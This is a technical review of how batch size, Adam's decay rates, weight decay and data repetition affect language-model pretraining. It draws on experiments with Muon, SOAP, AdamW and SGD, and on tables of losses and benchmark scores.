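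They concluded that every batch size they tried was below the critical size. In Zhang and colleagues' fit for Adam, the critical size for this amount of text is about 0.9 million tokens. Muon may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different data and definitions, so a direct comparison of optimisers is better evidence.

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) found that Muon generally needs fewer steps than AdamW at any batch size. The paper points out that needing fewer steps does not by itself mean a higher critical batch size. If Muon needed half as many steps at every batch size, larger batches would stop helping at the same point as with AdamW. Muon's critical batch size is higher only if its relative advantage grows with batch size.

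*Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) reports that the ratio of tokens AdamW needs to tokens Muon needs rises with the batch size. In contrast, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that, for a 320-million-parameter model, Muon's advantage was clearest at small to moderate batch sizes and narrowed at the largest. Muon's critical batch size also depended on the momentum setting, with lower momentum allowing larger batches, so differences in tuning could explain part of the disagreement.

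The largest test comes from the chipmaker Nvidia, where Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters with batches of 25 million to 100 million tokens for *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They found that AdamW became unstable and less efficient as the batch grew, while Muon continued to train well. They suggest that with so little gradient noise, Adam's running average of squared gradients becomes a poor basis for setting the step length, but they did not test this explanation.

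Khona and colleagues also tested SOAP, which applies Adam after rotating the gradients to account for correlations between weights. The original version failed at large batch sizes because it updated the rotation only every ten steps, using outdated gradients. Training diverged when they used this version on an 8-billion-parameter model. Once they updated the rotation at every step and changed how they estimated the correlations, SOAP did slightly better than Muon.

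They also report benchmark scores for one model, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table gives the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and averages for three other groups of tests.

| Test | AdamW, 25 million tokens | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
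| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

With Muon, tripling the batch size neither consistently improved nor consistently worsened results. However, only the two larger batches had a ramp-up, starting at 2 million tokens and doubling until they reached full size. Growing the batch during training improved results for Merrill and colleagues and for Zhou, Huang and colleagues, so the ramp-up may have hidden some of the harm from the larger batches here. The table has no scores for AdamW at 50 or 75 million tokens, so the evidence that AdamW does worse at those sizes comes from the loss curves.

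These models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In the 30-billion-parameter model, each token goes to 6 of 128 experts, so a batch of 25 million tokens gives each expert only about 1.2 million if the tokens are spread evenly. Most of the weights are in the experts, so most of the model trains at a much smaller effective batch size than the shared parts, such as the attention layers, which process the full batch. A model without experts might not tolerate such large batches.

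### Batch sizes in practice

Published training runs vary widely in batch size, even for similar amounts of text. In the table, the LLM-jp-4 figures cover the first phase of training for the two models that Liu and colleagues trained. The OLMo figures are the default settings that Merrill and colleagues give for that model, and the Nemotron-3 figures come from Khona and colleagues' experiments. The number of updates is approximate except for LLM-jp-4.

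| Model | Training tokens | Batch size (tokens) | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, smaller model | 6.3 trillion | 2.1 million | 3,000,000 |
| LLM-jp-4, larger model | 6.3 trillion | 4.2 million | 1,500,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 4 trillion | 2.1 million | 1,900,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano 30B, AdamW | 3 trillion | 25 million | 120,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano 30B, Muon | 3 trillion | 2 million, rising to 75 million | 40,000 |
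| Nemotron-3 72B, Muon | 1 trillion | 2 million, rising to 50 million | 20,000 |

Zhang and colleagues' fit, extrapolated far beyond their experiments, gives a critical batch size of about 18 million tokens for a run of 6.3 trillion tokens and 12 million for a run of 3 trillion. The LLM-jp-4 developers stayed well below the estimated critical size. Khona and colleagues went well above it, but they trained mixture-of-experts models, for which the estimate may be too low.

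Developers choose a batch size to suit the number of processors available, the deadline and the cost of extra tokens. They rarely train a second copy of a large model with a different batch size to see which is better, so the batch sizes in the table don't show which size produces the best model. The models also differ in size, data, design and optimiser, so comparing their benchmark scores would reveal little about the effect of batch size.

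Batch size may not matter much within a fairly wide range. Schaipp estimated which batch sizes waste no more than 5% of the computation compared with the best one, and found that the largest was about four times the smallest. A developer with fewer processors could therefore use the smallest batch size in that range instead of the largest with little increase in loss, but the run would need about four times as many updates.

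## Optimiser settings and very small batches in language models

In many language-model experiments, training with batches below a certain size gives a higher loss, and some small-batch runs have sudden loss spikes. Marek and colleagues attribute much of this to a setting in Adam that most developers leave unchanged when they change the batch size. After they adjusted it, language models trained on one sequence per update performed about as well as models trained on hundreds per update, for the same number of tokens.

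### Adam's memory, measured in tokens

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of its gradients, and v, the average of its squared gradients. If g is the gradient on the current batch, then, leaving out some minor corrections, one update is

m_new = β₁ × m_old + (1 − β₁) × g

v_new = β₂ × v_old + (1 − β₂) × g²

θ_new = θ_old − η × m_new / √v_new

The decay rates β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Language-model developers often set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to a value between 0.95 and 0.98.

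A gradient's contribution to v shrinks by a factor of β₂ at every update, so it halves after n updates, where β₂ⁿ = ½. For β₂ = 0.95, n is about 13.5. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, 13.5 updates cover about 14 million tokens at a batch size of 512 sequences, but only about 28,000 at a batch size of one.

An average over so little text can make the optimiser move a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose a weight's gradient is −1 on nine examples out of ten and +10 on the tenth, so the average gradient is 0.1. In the extreme case where v covers only the current example and m does no averaging either, Adam divides each gradient by its own size. This gives −1 nine times and +1 once, which average −0.8, so the weight moves the wrong way. If v is averaged over many examples instead, √v is about 3.3 for every example, and the scaled gradients average +0.03, which has the right sign. Large batches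 reduce the problem because each gradient is already an average over many examples.

Marek and colleagues therefore keep the half-life of v fixed in tokens. With B sequences of S tokens per batch, a half-life of t tokens lasts t/(BS) updates, so

β₂^(t/(BS)) = ½

For a new batch size B\* and the same t, the new decay rate must satisfy the same equation with B\* in place of B. This gives

β₂\* = β₂^(B\*/B)

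Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to one raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. A gradient's contribution then takes about 6,900 updates to halve, which is still 14 million tokens. Marek and colleagues leave β₁ at 0.9 because that value worked well at every batch size, although this shortens its half-life in tokens. They have no theoretical explanation for why the rule for β₂ works.

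### Training on one sequence at a time

In their most thorough experiment, they trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens of educational web text. They tested Adam, Muon, plain SGD and Adafactor, a version of Adam that uses less memory, with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences (512 to 2.1 million tokens). For each optimiser and batch size, they searched for the best learning rate and decay rates. All four optimisers reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch size and did worse as the batch grew. The differences between optimisers were small at a batch size of one and large at 4,096.

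The poor results at a batch size of 4,096 are unsurprising, since 600 million tokens allow only 286 updates at that size. The result at a batch size of one is more informative, because training at that size was expected to be unstable. It was also the easiest size to tune. When Marek and colleagues varied the learning rate, β₁ or β₂ around its best value, the loss hardly changed at a batch size of one but rose sharply with large batches.

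They then repeated an experiment by Lechao Xiao, who had trained a small language model with β₂ fixed at 0.95 and found that batches of 16 and 32 sequences did worse than batches of 128 and 256. When they rescaled β₂ by the half-life rule, the smaller batches did as well as the larger ones.

Marek and colleagues compared a batch size of one with AdamW at 512 sequences, using models of 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. On the larger model, trained on 10 billion tokens, Adam and Adafactor with a batch size of one both reached a lower loss than the AdamW baseline, and plain SGD matched it. However, they did not tune the baseline, which used published settings for an earlier model of the same size, GPT-3, while they tried four learning rates each for SGD and Adafactor. When they tuned every optimiser's learning rate on the 124-million-parameter model, Adam and Adafactor only matched the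 baseline, and SGD did slightly worse. The evidence is therefore stronger that a batch size of one can match batches of 512 sequences than that it can beat them.

Low-precision number formats can also harm small-batch training. Developers sometimes store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. If a weight is 1 and each update should raise it by 0.001, ordinary rounding returns it to 1 every time, so a thousand updates leave it unchanged, whereas a single update of 1 would register. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, nearly removed this problem in Marek and colleagues' pre-training test.

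### Why plain SGD works with small batches

Researchers had long regarded plain SGD as nearly useless for language models, but Marek and colleagues made it competitive at a batch size of one without using momentum. Small-batch training takes short steps, which overshoot less in steep directions, so there is less oscillation for momentum to cancel.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) independently reached a similar result in *Is your batch size the problem?*, though they used SGD with momentum. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens and found that SGD came close to Adam with batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, but fell far behind with batches of 1,024 sequences. In longer runs with batches of about 16,000 tokens, SGD beat Adam in models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters. But they kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95 throughout. If 0.95 suits batches of half a million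 tokens, the half-life rule gives about 0.998 for batches of 16,000, so poor tuning may explain some of SGD's advantage.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, extended the comparison to images, DNA sequences and molecular graphs. In every setting, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied and was much larger for images. They mostly set β₁ and β₂ to the same value, but near a batch size of one, tuning them separately improved Adam and brought its performance closer to SGD's, as Marek and colleagues' results would suggest.

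### How other settings distort the comparison

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reported the problem with β₂ before Marek and colleagues did. Porian and colleagues trained 642 small models with different learning rates, batch sizes and values of β₂, and found that 0.95 was too low for batches of 128 sequences (262,000 tokens) or fewer. When they analysed only the runs with β₂ = 0.95, the best batch size for small models appeared to stop shrinking with model size. Including runs at 0.99 and 0.999 restored a clear trend.

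Even then, Porian and colleagues found a best batch size below which the loss rose, and they suggested that further tuning might be needed. In one check that shows why, they trained a 901-million-parameter model on 14 billion tokens and got a loss of 2.943 with 640 sequences per batch but 3.050 with 160. They tried only one learning rate at 160 sequences and did not adjust β₂, which the half-life rule would have raised from 0.95 to 0.987. The result shows that a smaller batch does worse with settings chosen for a larger one, but not that it does worse at its own best settings.

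Weight decay causes a similar problem. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every update, where λ is the weight decay, so the influence of an old update fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) further updates. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma and colleagues express this memory as a fraction of the whole run. A run on D tokens has D/B updates, with B in tokens, so the fraction is

τ = B / (ηλD)

Halving the batch size B without changing the learning rate η or the weight decay λ halves the amount of training text that the final weights reflect. Keeping τ constant at a given learning rate requires λ to be proportional to B. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best weight decay followed this rule until the batch became too large to use tokens efficiently. Under the rule, a weight decay of 0.1 at 512 sequences falls to 0.0002 at a batch size of one, so Marek and colleagues lost little by switching weight decay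 off.

The table shows some of Bergsma and colleagues' validation losses for a 610-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. Batch sizes are given in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Batch size | Standard settings | Learning rate tuned | Weight decay tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 126 | 2.570 | 2.570 | 2.565 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 1,008 | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
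| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

Tuning the weight decay halved the smallest batch's disadvantage relative to a batch of 252 sequences, from 0.032 to 0.016. Bergsma and colleagues could not explain the remaining gap. They had kept β₂ at 0.95 and named Adam's decay rates as a possible cause, but did not investigate further because they saw little practical use for such small batches.

There is less agreement about the learning rate. Under the square-root rule, it should rise 32-fold when the batch grows from one sequence to 1,024, but Marek and colleagues found that a roughly threefold increase worked better. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) suggest why no single rule may work. Square-root scaling suits directions in which noise dominates, the case McCandlish and colleagues assumed when they argued for it. Where the gradient is much larger than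 the noise, even a small batch nearly always gives the right direction for a weight to move. A larger batch there improves each step very little but reduces the number of steps, so the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. A network has directions of both kinds but usually uses the same learning rate for all of them.

Dang and colleagues also tested 216 combinations of scaling rules on a language model, using Muon for most of the weights and AdamW for the rest. The best overall combination left the learning rates and β₁ unchanged, adjusted β₂ by the half-life rule and raised Muon's weight decay in proportion to the batch size. This supports both Marek and colleagues and Bergsma and colleagues, but only for batches growing from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, and square-root scaling of the learning rates worked better up to 512,000 tokens. In single-pass training on images,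 a different combination worked best.

Cattaneo and Shigida also favour a higher β₂ for small batches, but their reason is its effect on sharpness, whereas the half-life rule concerns how quickly a model learns.

### Faster learning, not less overfitting

Marek and colleagues used each piece of text only once in their pre-training runs, so reduced overfitting cannot explain their good results with small batches. In the repeat of Xiao's experiment, changing β₂ let the small batches catch up at the same batch size. Better use of noisy gradients explains this more simply than a benefit from the noise itself.

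Dang and colleagues have more direct evidence of where large batches do worse. They took saved versions of a model trained with batches of 128,000 tokens and continued training each for 134 million tokens, either as before or with batches 16 times larger. The larger batches led to a higher loss. They then kept the small-batch updates in only 768 of the model's 85 million directions, the ones where the loss curved most steeply after allowing for Muon's rescaling. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the difference in loss, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. Gradients go out of date fastest in steep directions, so the result fits Masters and Luschi's stale-gradient argument. The effect disappeared near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

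The good results at a batch size of one come from runs of at most 10 billion tokens and may not extend to runs of trillions. Marek and colleagues expect small batches to be efficient while a model is still far from its lowest possible loss, but noise matters more later in training. That fits the results of Fazla and colleagues, whose language models reached a lower loss when the batch grew during training than when it stayed small or large throughout.

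### Gradient accumulation and large clusters

When a batch does not fit into a processor's memory, developers often use gradient accumulation. The program computes gradients for several small batches and adds them up before updating the weights. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a run on three graphics cards that each processed 19 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time. The cards did this nine times before each update, for a total of 525,312 tokens, to match an earlier run on eight cards as closely as possible.

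Without such a reason, Marek and colleagues consider accumulation wasteful. Those three cards could have updated the weights after every 58,368 tokens, making nine times as many updates from the same gradient calculations. Accumulation also takes up memory to store the running sum. Marek and colleagues make an exception for training several copies of a model over a slow connection, since fewer updates mean fewer exchanges of gradients.

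Small batches can save further memory by making simpler optimisers practical. For a layer with 2,048 × 8,192 weights, Adam stores 33.6 million running averages and Adafactor about 10,000, while plain SGD stores none. The saving is most useful in fine-tuning, where memory is often a tighter limit than computing time.

Marek and colleagues claim equal or better performance for a given amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations rather than hours. A processor must read the model's weights from memory for every batch, so when a batch has too few tokens, the processor spends much of its time waiting. In their experiments, batches of one or two sequences reduced processor utilisation by roughly 30% to 70%. They advise against batches that small and recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy. That can be a few thousand tokens on one processor, or 5 million on a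 cluster of 10,000 processors that each need 500 tokens.

Even with enough tokens per processor, training with a smaller batch on a cluster uses fewer processors at once and takes longer. Larger batches are faster but can lead to a higher loss. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that AdamW's loss on a small model trained on 2.5 billion tokens rose from 3.370 with batches of half a million tokens to 3.956 with batches of 2 million, even with the learning rate tuned for each batch size.

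At the largest scale, developers have little choice but to use large batches, because very small ones would require too many updates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, describes a plan to train a 375-billion-parameter model with batches of 67 million tokens. The developers chose 34 million after comparing scaled-down versions of both batch sizes on smaller models. At that size, the model's 15.1 trillion training tokens required about 450,000 updates. Using one sequence of 8,192 tokens per update would have required 1.8 billion updates, which would take nearly six years at ten updates a second.

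## When data are repeated, smaller batches help again

Developers may eventually run out of new text to train on. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. Developers also often train on their best sources several times and leave out weaker ones. Both trends bring language models closer to the conditions of the image experiments, where gradient noise could limit overfitting to a fixed training set.

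### How much current pre-training repeats

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on data repetition. The company trained Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.73 passes. Training averaged 2.32 passes through the code, 2.11 through scientific and technical text, 1.51 through English web pages and 0.71 through web pages in other languages.

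Some recent runs repeated their data less than Beam did, and others repeated it more. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small open model trained on 400 billion tokens from a collection of 450 billion, so it saw no document twice. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that made four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text in their first stage of training. Their developers had found earlier that repeating good text can work better than a single pass over a larger collection of lower average quality. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports repeating the best web pages several times and excluding the medium-quality ones.

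Experiments for *Olmo 3* (2025) support repeating the best text most. The developers trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, either keeping only documents above a quality threshold and repeating them equally, or repeating higher-quality documents more often. The second method did better at every level of repetition they tried.

Small sources can be repeated more heavily even when average repetition is low. In the largest data mix for the final stage of pre-training in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Wikipedia, mathematical text, and Stack Exchange questions and answers each appeared four times.

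Some developers rewrite text instead of repeating it. Poolside trained its two Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens each, drawn from about 27 trillion unique tokens. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company repeated some small, high-quality collections too often when training the first model, so it had a language model rephrase them for the second. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. The company that prepared the data had generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rephrasing web pages. Rephrasing an article adds little new information, so counts of unique tokens may understate how much the training data repeats.

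### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much repetition costs. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. They summarised their results with a formula for the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

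effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. With that value, four passes over 100 billion tokens are worth about 372 billion new tokens, close to the full 400 billion. Sixteen passes process 1.6 trillion tokens but are worth only about 1.05 trillion new ones. The formula's upper limit, for any number of passes, is also 1.6 trillion.

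*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model. A 59-million-parameter model made two passes over 25 billion tokens and did about as well as it would have with 46.2 billion new ones. The second pass was worth about 85% as much as new text, although small errors in measuring the loss could put the figure between 63% and 112%. For a fixed number of training tokens, repetition raised the loss at every model size.

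Training for too many epochs can make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, although under their formula extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. Kim and colleagues studied the problem with a fixed 200 million tokens of training text and no limit on computation. When they trained a 300-million-parameter model for too many epochs, its validation loss rose while its training loss kept falling. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million.

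Stronger regularisation solved much of this problem. Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs for each model, and the best weight decay for the two largest was 3.2, over 30 times the usual value. Larger models then did better than smaller ones, and they estimated by extrapolation that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than that.

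Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found much the same with 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. For a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens, tuning the weight decay and learning rate as well as the number of epochs lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Models needed less regularisation with more text; the best weight decay for their 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 3.2 with 100 million tokens to 0.8 with 400 million. Training on copies of the text with random tokens hidden further reduced the loss, by about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

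Neither group tuned the batch size for repeated data. Kim and colleagues used 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, because smaller batches had done better in a test and this was the smallest that suited their hardware. They cited Keskar and colleagues and Smith and colleagues for the same finding. But Kim and colleagues' test lasted one epoch, so the model had no repeated examples to overfit. Batches of 64 sequences allow only about 800 updates on 200 million tokens, and larger batches allow fewer, which is a simpler explanation for the result. Xu, Wu and colleagues used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens throughout, the same number of tokens per batch.

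### A U-shaped curve

Sewon Min tested batch size directly in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, training models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a pool of 1 billion tokens of filtered web text. Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for every model and batch size, so large-batch runs could continue for as many epochs as helped. The table gives the lowest validation loss for each combination of model and batch size, with the number of epochs in brackets. Each sequence has 4,096 tokens.

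| Batch size (sequences) | Batch size (tokens) | 153 million parameters | 474 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66,000 | not tested | not tested | 3.017 (20) |
| 32 | 131,000 | 3.350 (88) | 3.113 (32) | 3.001 (20) |
| 64 | 262,000 | 3.332 (112) | 3.093 (32) | 2.977 (20) |
| 128 | 524,000 | 3.341 (72) | 3.101 (40) | 2.998 (16) |
| 256 | 1.0 million | 3.360 (48) | 3.102 (32) | 3.037 (12) |
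| 512 | 2.1 million | 3.416 (40) | 3.136 (24) | 3.124 (8) |

Plotted against batch size, each model's losses form a U shape with its lowest point at 64 sequences. The differences for the largest model are too big to be chance. When Min repeated some of its runs on three separate samples of a billion tokens, the standard deviation of the loss between samples was at most about 0.003, and batches of 64 sequences gave the lowest loss each time.

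Large batches do worse early in training because they make too few updates, and later because they generalise less well. A pass over the pool takes about 3,800 updates with 64 sequences per batch but fewer than 500 with 512. After a single pass, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a validation loss of 3.397 with the smaller batch and 4.000 with the larger one. With more passes, the large-batch run's training loss fell below that of the small-batch run, but its validation loss stayed higher and then began to rise, from 3.124 after 8 passes to 3.198 after 12. Smith and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained with large batches had lower training loss but did worse on new data.

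Min also compared batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences at equal numbers of updates, using a different method of ordering the data. After 3,815 updates, the larger batch had a slightly lower loss (3.128 compared with 3.137). After 5,722 updates, the smaller batch had the lower loss (3.091 compared with 3.122), although the larger-batch run had gone through the text twice as many times. Vyas and colleagues also saw small-batch runs overtake large-batch runs when data were repeated, but never in a single pass.

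At the other end of the curve, batches of 16 and 64 sequences gave similar training losses at first. Later, the run with 16 had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss. Min concludes that making four times as many updates per epoch eventually led to overfitting. If more gradient noise always reduced overfitting, the run with 16 sequences should have overfitted less.

Overfitting may not fully explain the poor result with 16 sequences either, because that batch size already had a higher validation loss before any text had repeated. The gap was 0.023 after one pass, 0.039 after four and 0.040 after twenty. Adam's settings could explain part of the early gap. Min kept β₂ at 0.95 for every batch size, whereas the half-life rule of Marek and colleagues would raise it to 0.987 when the batch shrinks from 64 sequences to 16.

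### Comparison with single-pass training

Two formulas fitted to single-pass training, one of them from DeepSeek, predict larger batches than Min found best. For the compute that the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in 20 passes over its data, they predict batches of 1.233 million and 0.747 million tokens. The best batch in the experiment had 0.262 million tokens, so the predictions are 4.7 and 2.9 times that size.

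This comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of repetition, because formulas for the best batch size often disagree. Min's single-pass runs show that small batches can also use new text more efficiently at this scale. A single pass with 64 sequences per batch needed about 8 billion tokens to match the best repeated-data run at that batch size, while a single pass with 1,024 sequences per batch needed about 16 billion to match the same run. The large-batch runs whose validation loss rose as their training loss fell are stronger evidence that small batches have a benefit specific to repeated data.

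The batch size also affects how many times developers can repeat text with little harm to the model. Min found that with larger batches, repeated text stays nearly as good as new text for more epochs but fewer updates. So the four epochs that Muennighoff and colleagues found almost harmless are not a fixed limit.

### Other regularisation and larger pools

If small batches help by limiting overfitting, other ways of limiting it should reduce their advantage. Min tried several with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. One was to change how the training program presents the text. Kim and colleagues had used the same sequences in the same order in every epoch, but a program can also shuffle the sequences, or shuffle whole documents and cut them into new sequences. Min also used a single table of embeddings, the weights that link tokens to the model's internal signals, for both input and output,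 and applied weight decay to it.

| Training method | Loss with 64 sequences | Loss with 512 sequences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order every epoch | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Shuffled sequences | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| Documents cut into new sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| New sequences, shared embeddings with weight decay | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

Each change helped the larger batch more, and together they removed over half of the difference. Label smoothing and gradient penalties had similarly made up for some of the missing noise in large-batch image training. With all the changes, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128 sequences for the two smaller models but stayed at 64 for the largest. Min suggests that the extra regularisation made gradient noise less useful.

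The best batch size also grew with the size of the text pool. Min tested pools of 0.333 billion, 1 billion and 3 billion tokens and fitted the best batch size to a power law in the number of unique tokens, with an exponent of 0.357. On this fit, ten times as much text multiplies the best batch size by about 2.3, whereas Smith and Le's theory predicts a factor of ten at a fixed learning rate. The fit is fairly loose and uses only twelve combinations of model and pool size, three of them from an additional, smaller pool.

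These results fit the idea that gradient noise acts as an implicit regulariser, which Min calls the likely explanation. But they do not isolate noise as the cause, because changing the batch size also changes the number of updates and the best learning rate and weight decay. A direct test would add noise to large batches, as Mori and Ueda did with image classifiers. When Min tried this, the gradients repeatedly spiked and training became unstable, so the attempt provides little evidence about whether noise caused the benefit. Shrinking the batch during training did not help either.

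A more promising method was DiLoCo, in which several copies of a model train separately on smaller batches and periodically combine their changes. It raised accuracy on HellaSwag by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary large-batch training for the same number of updates. But it did not consistently lower the validation loss, so Min considers the result inconclusive.

### Training against a deadline

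Reaching the lowest losses in these experiments took many updates. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 20 passes with batches of 64 sequences required about 76,000 updates, while 8 passes with batches of 512 required about 3,800. Min therefore also looked for the best batch size under a time limit measured in updates.

Large batches do better with short deadlines because they get through more text in the same number of updates. In 8,000 updates, a run with 64 sequences per batch goes through a billion tokens about twice, and a run with 512 goes through them about 17 times. As the deadline lengthens, the large-batch run starts to overfit and the small-batch run has time to catch up. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a larger batch on 64 processors did best at about 8,000 updates, but a smaller batch on 16 processors gave a lower loss at about 32,000. When data repeat, using more processors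 to enlarge the batch can therefore produce a worse model with the same deadline.

To illustrate the problem at a larger scale, Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The fitted formulas suggest about 214 passes over the data with 1,536 sequences per batch. That is 340 million updates, which would take about 22.6 years on 6,144 processors at 2.1 seconds per update. In a simulation of a similar set-up, dividing each copy of the model among eight times as many processors made updates 3.75 times faster. At that speed, the run would still take about six years.

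Min presents the numbers only as an illustration, because the extrapolation is to a pool more than 3,000 times larger than any in the experiments and a model nearly 50 times larger. The suggested batch of 1,536 sequences contains 6.3 million tokens, more than either LLM-jp-4 model used in its first phase of training. If the formula held at that scale, the best batch for repeated data would be small only compared with the largest batches now in use, such as the 24-million-token batch of Poolside's second Laguna model.

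Current developers also repeat their data far fewer times than Min did. With the pool of 1 billion tokens, Min's best run for each model made between 20 and 240 passes, compared with an average of 1.73 for Beam and four in the first stage of the Loopie models. After four passes with 64 sequences per batch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was still improving quickly. The results may also depend on the optimiser, AdamW, and on the kind of text. All three of Min's models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all of their weights, and Min thinks mixture-of-experts models are especially likely to behave differently.
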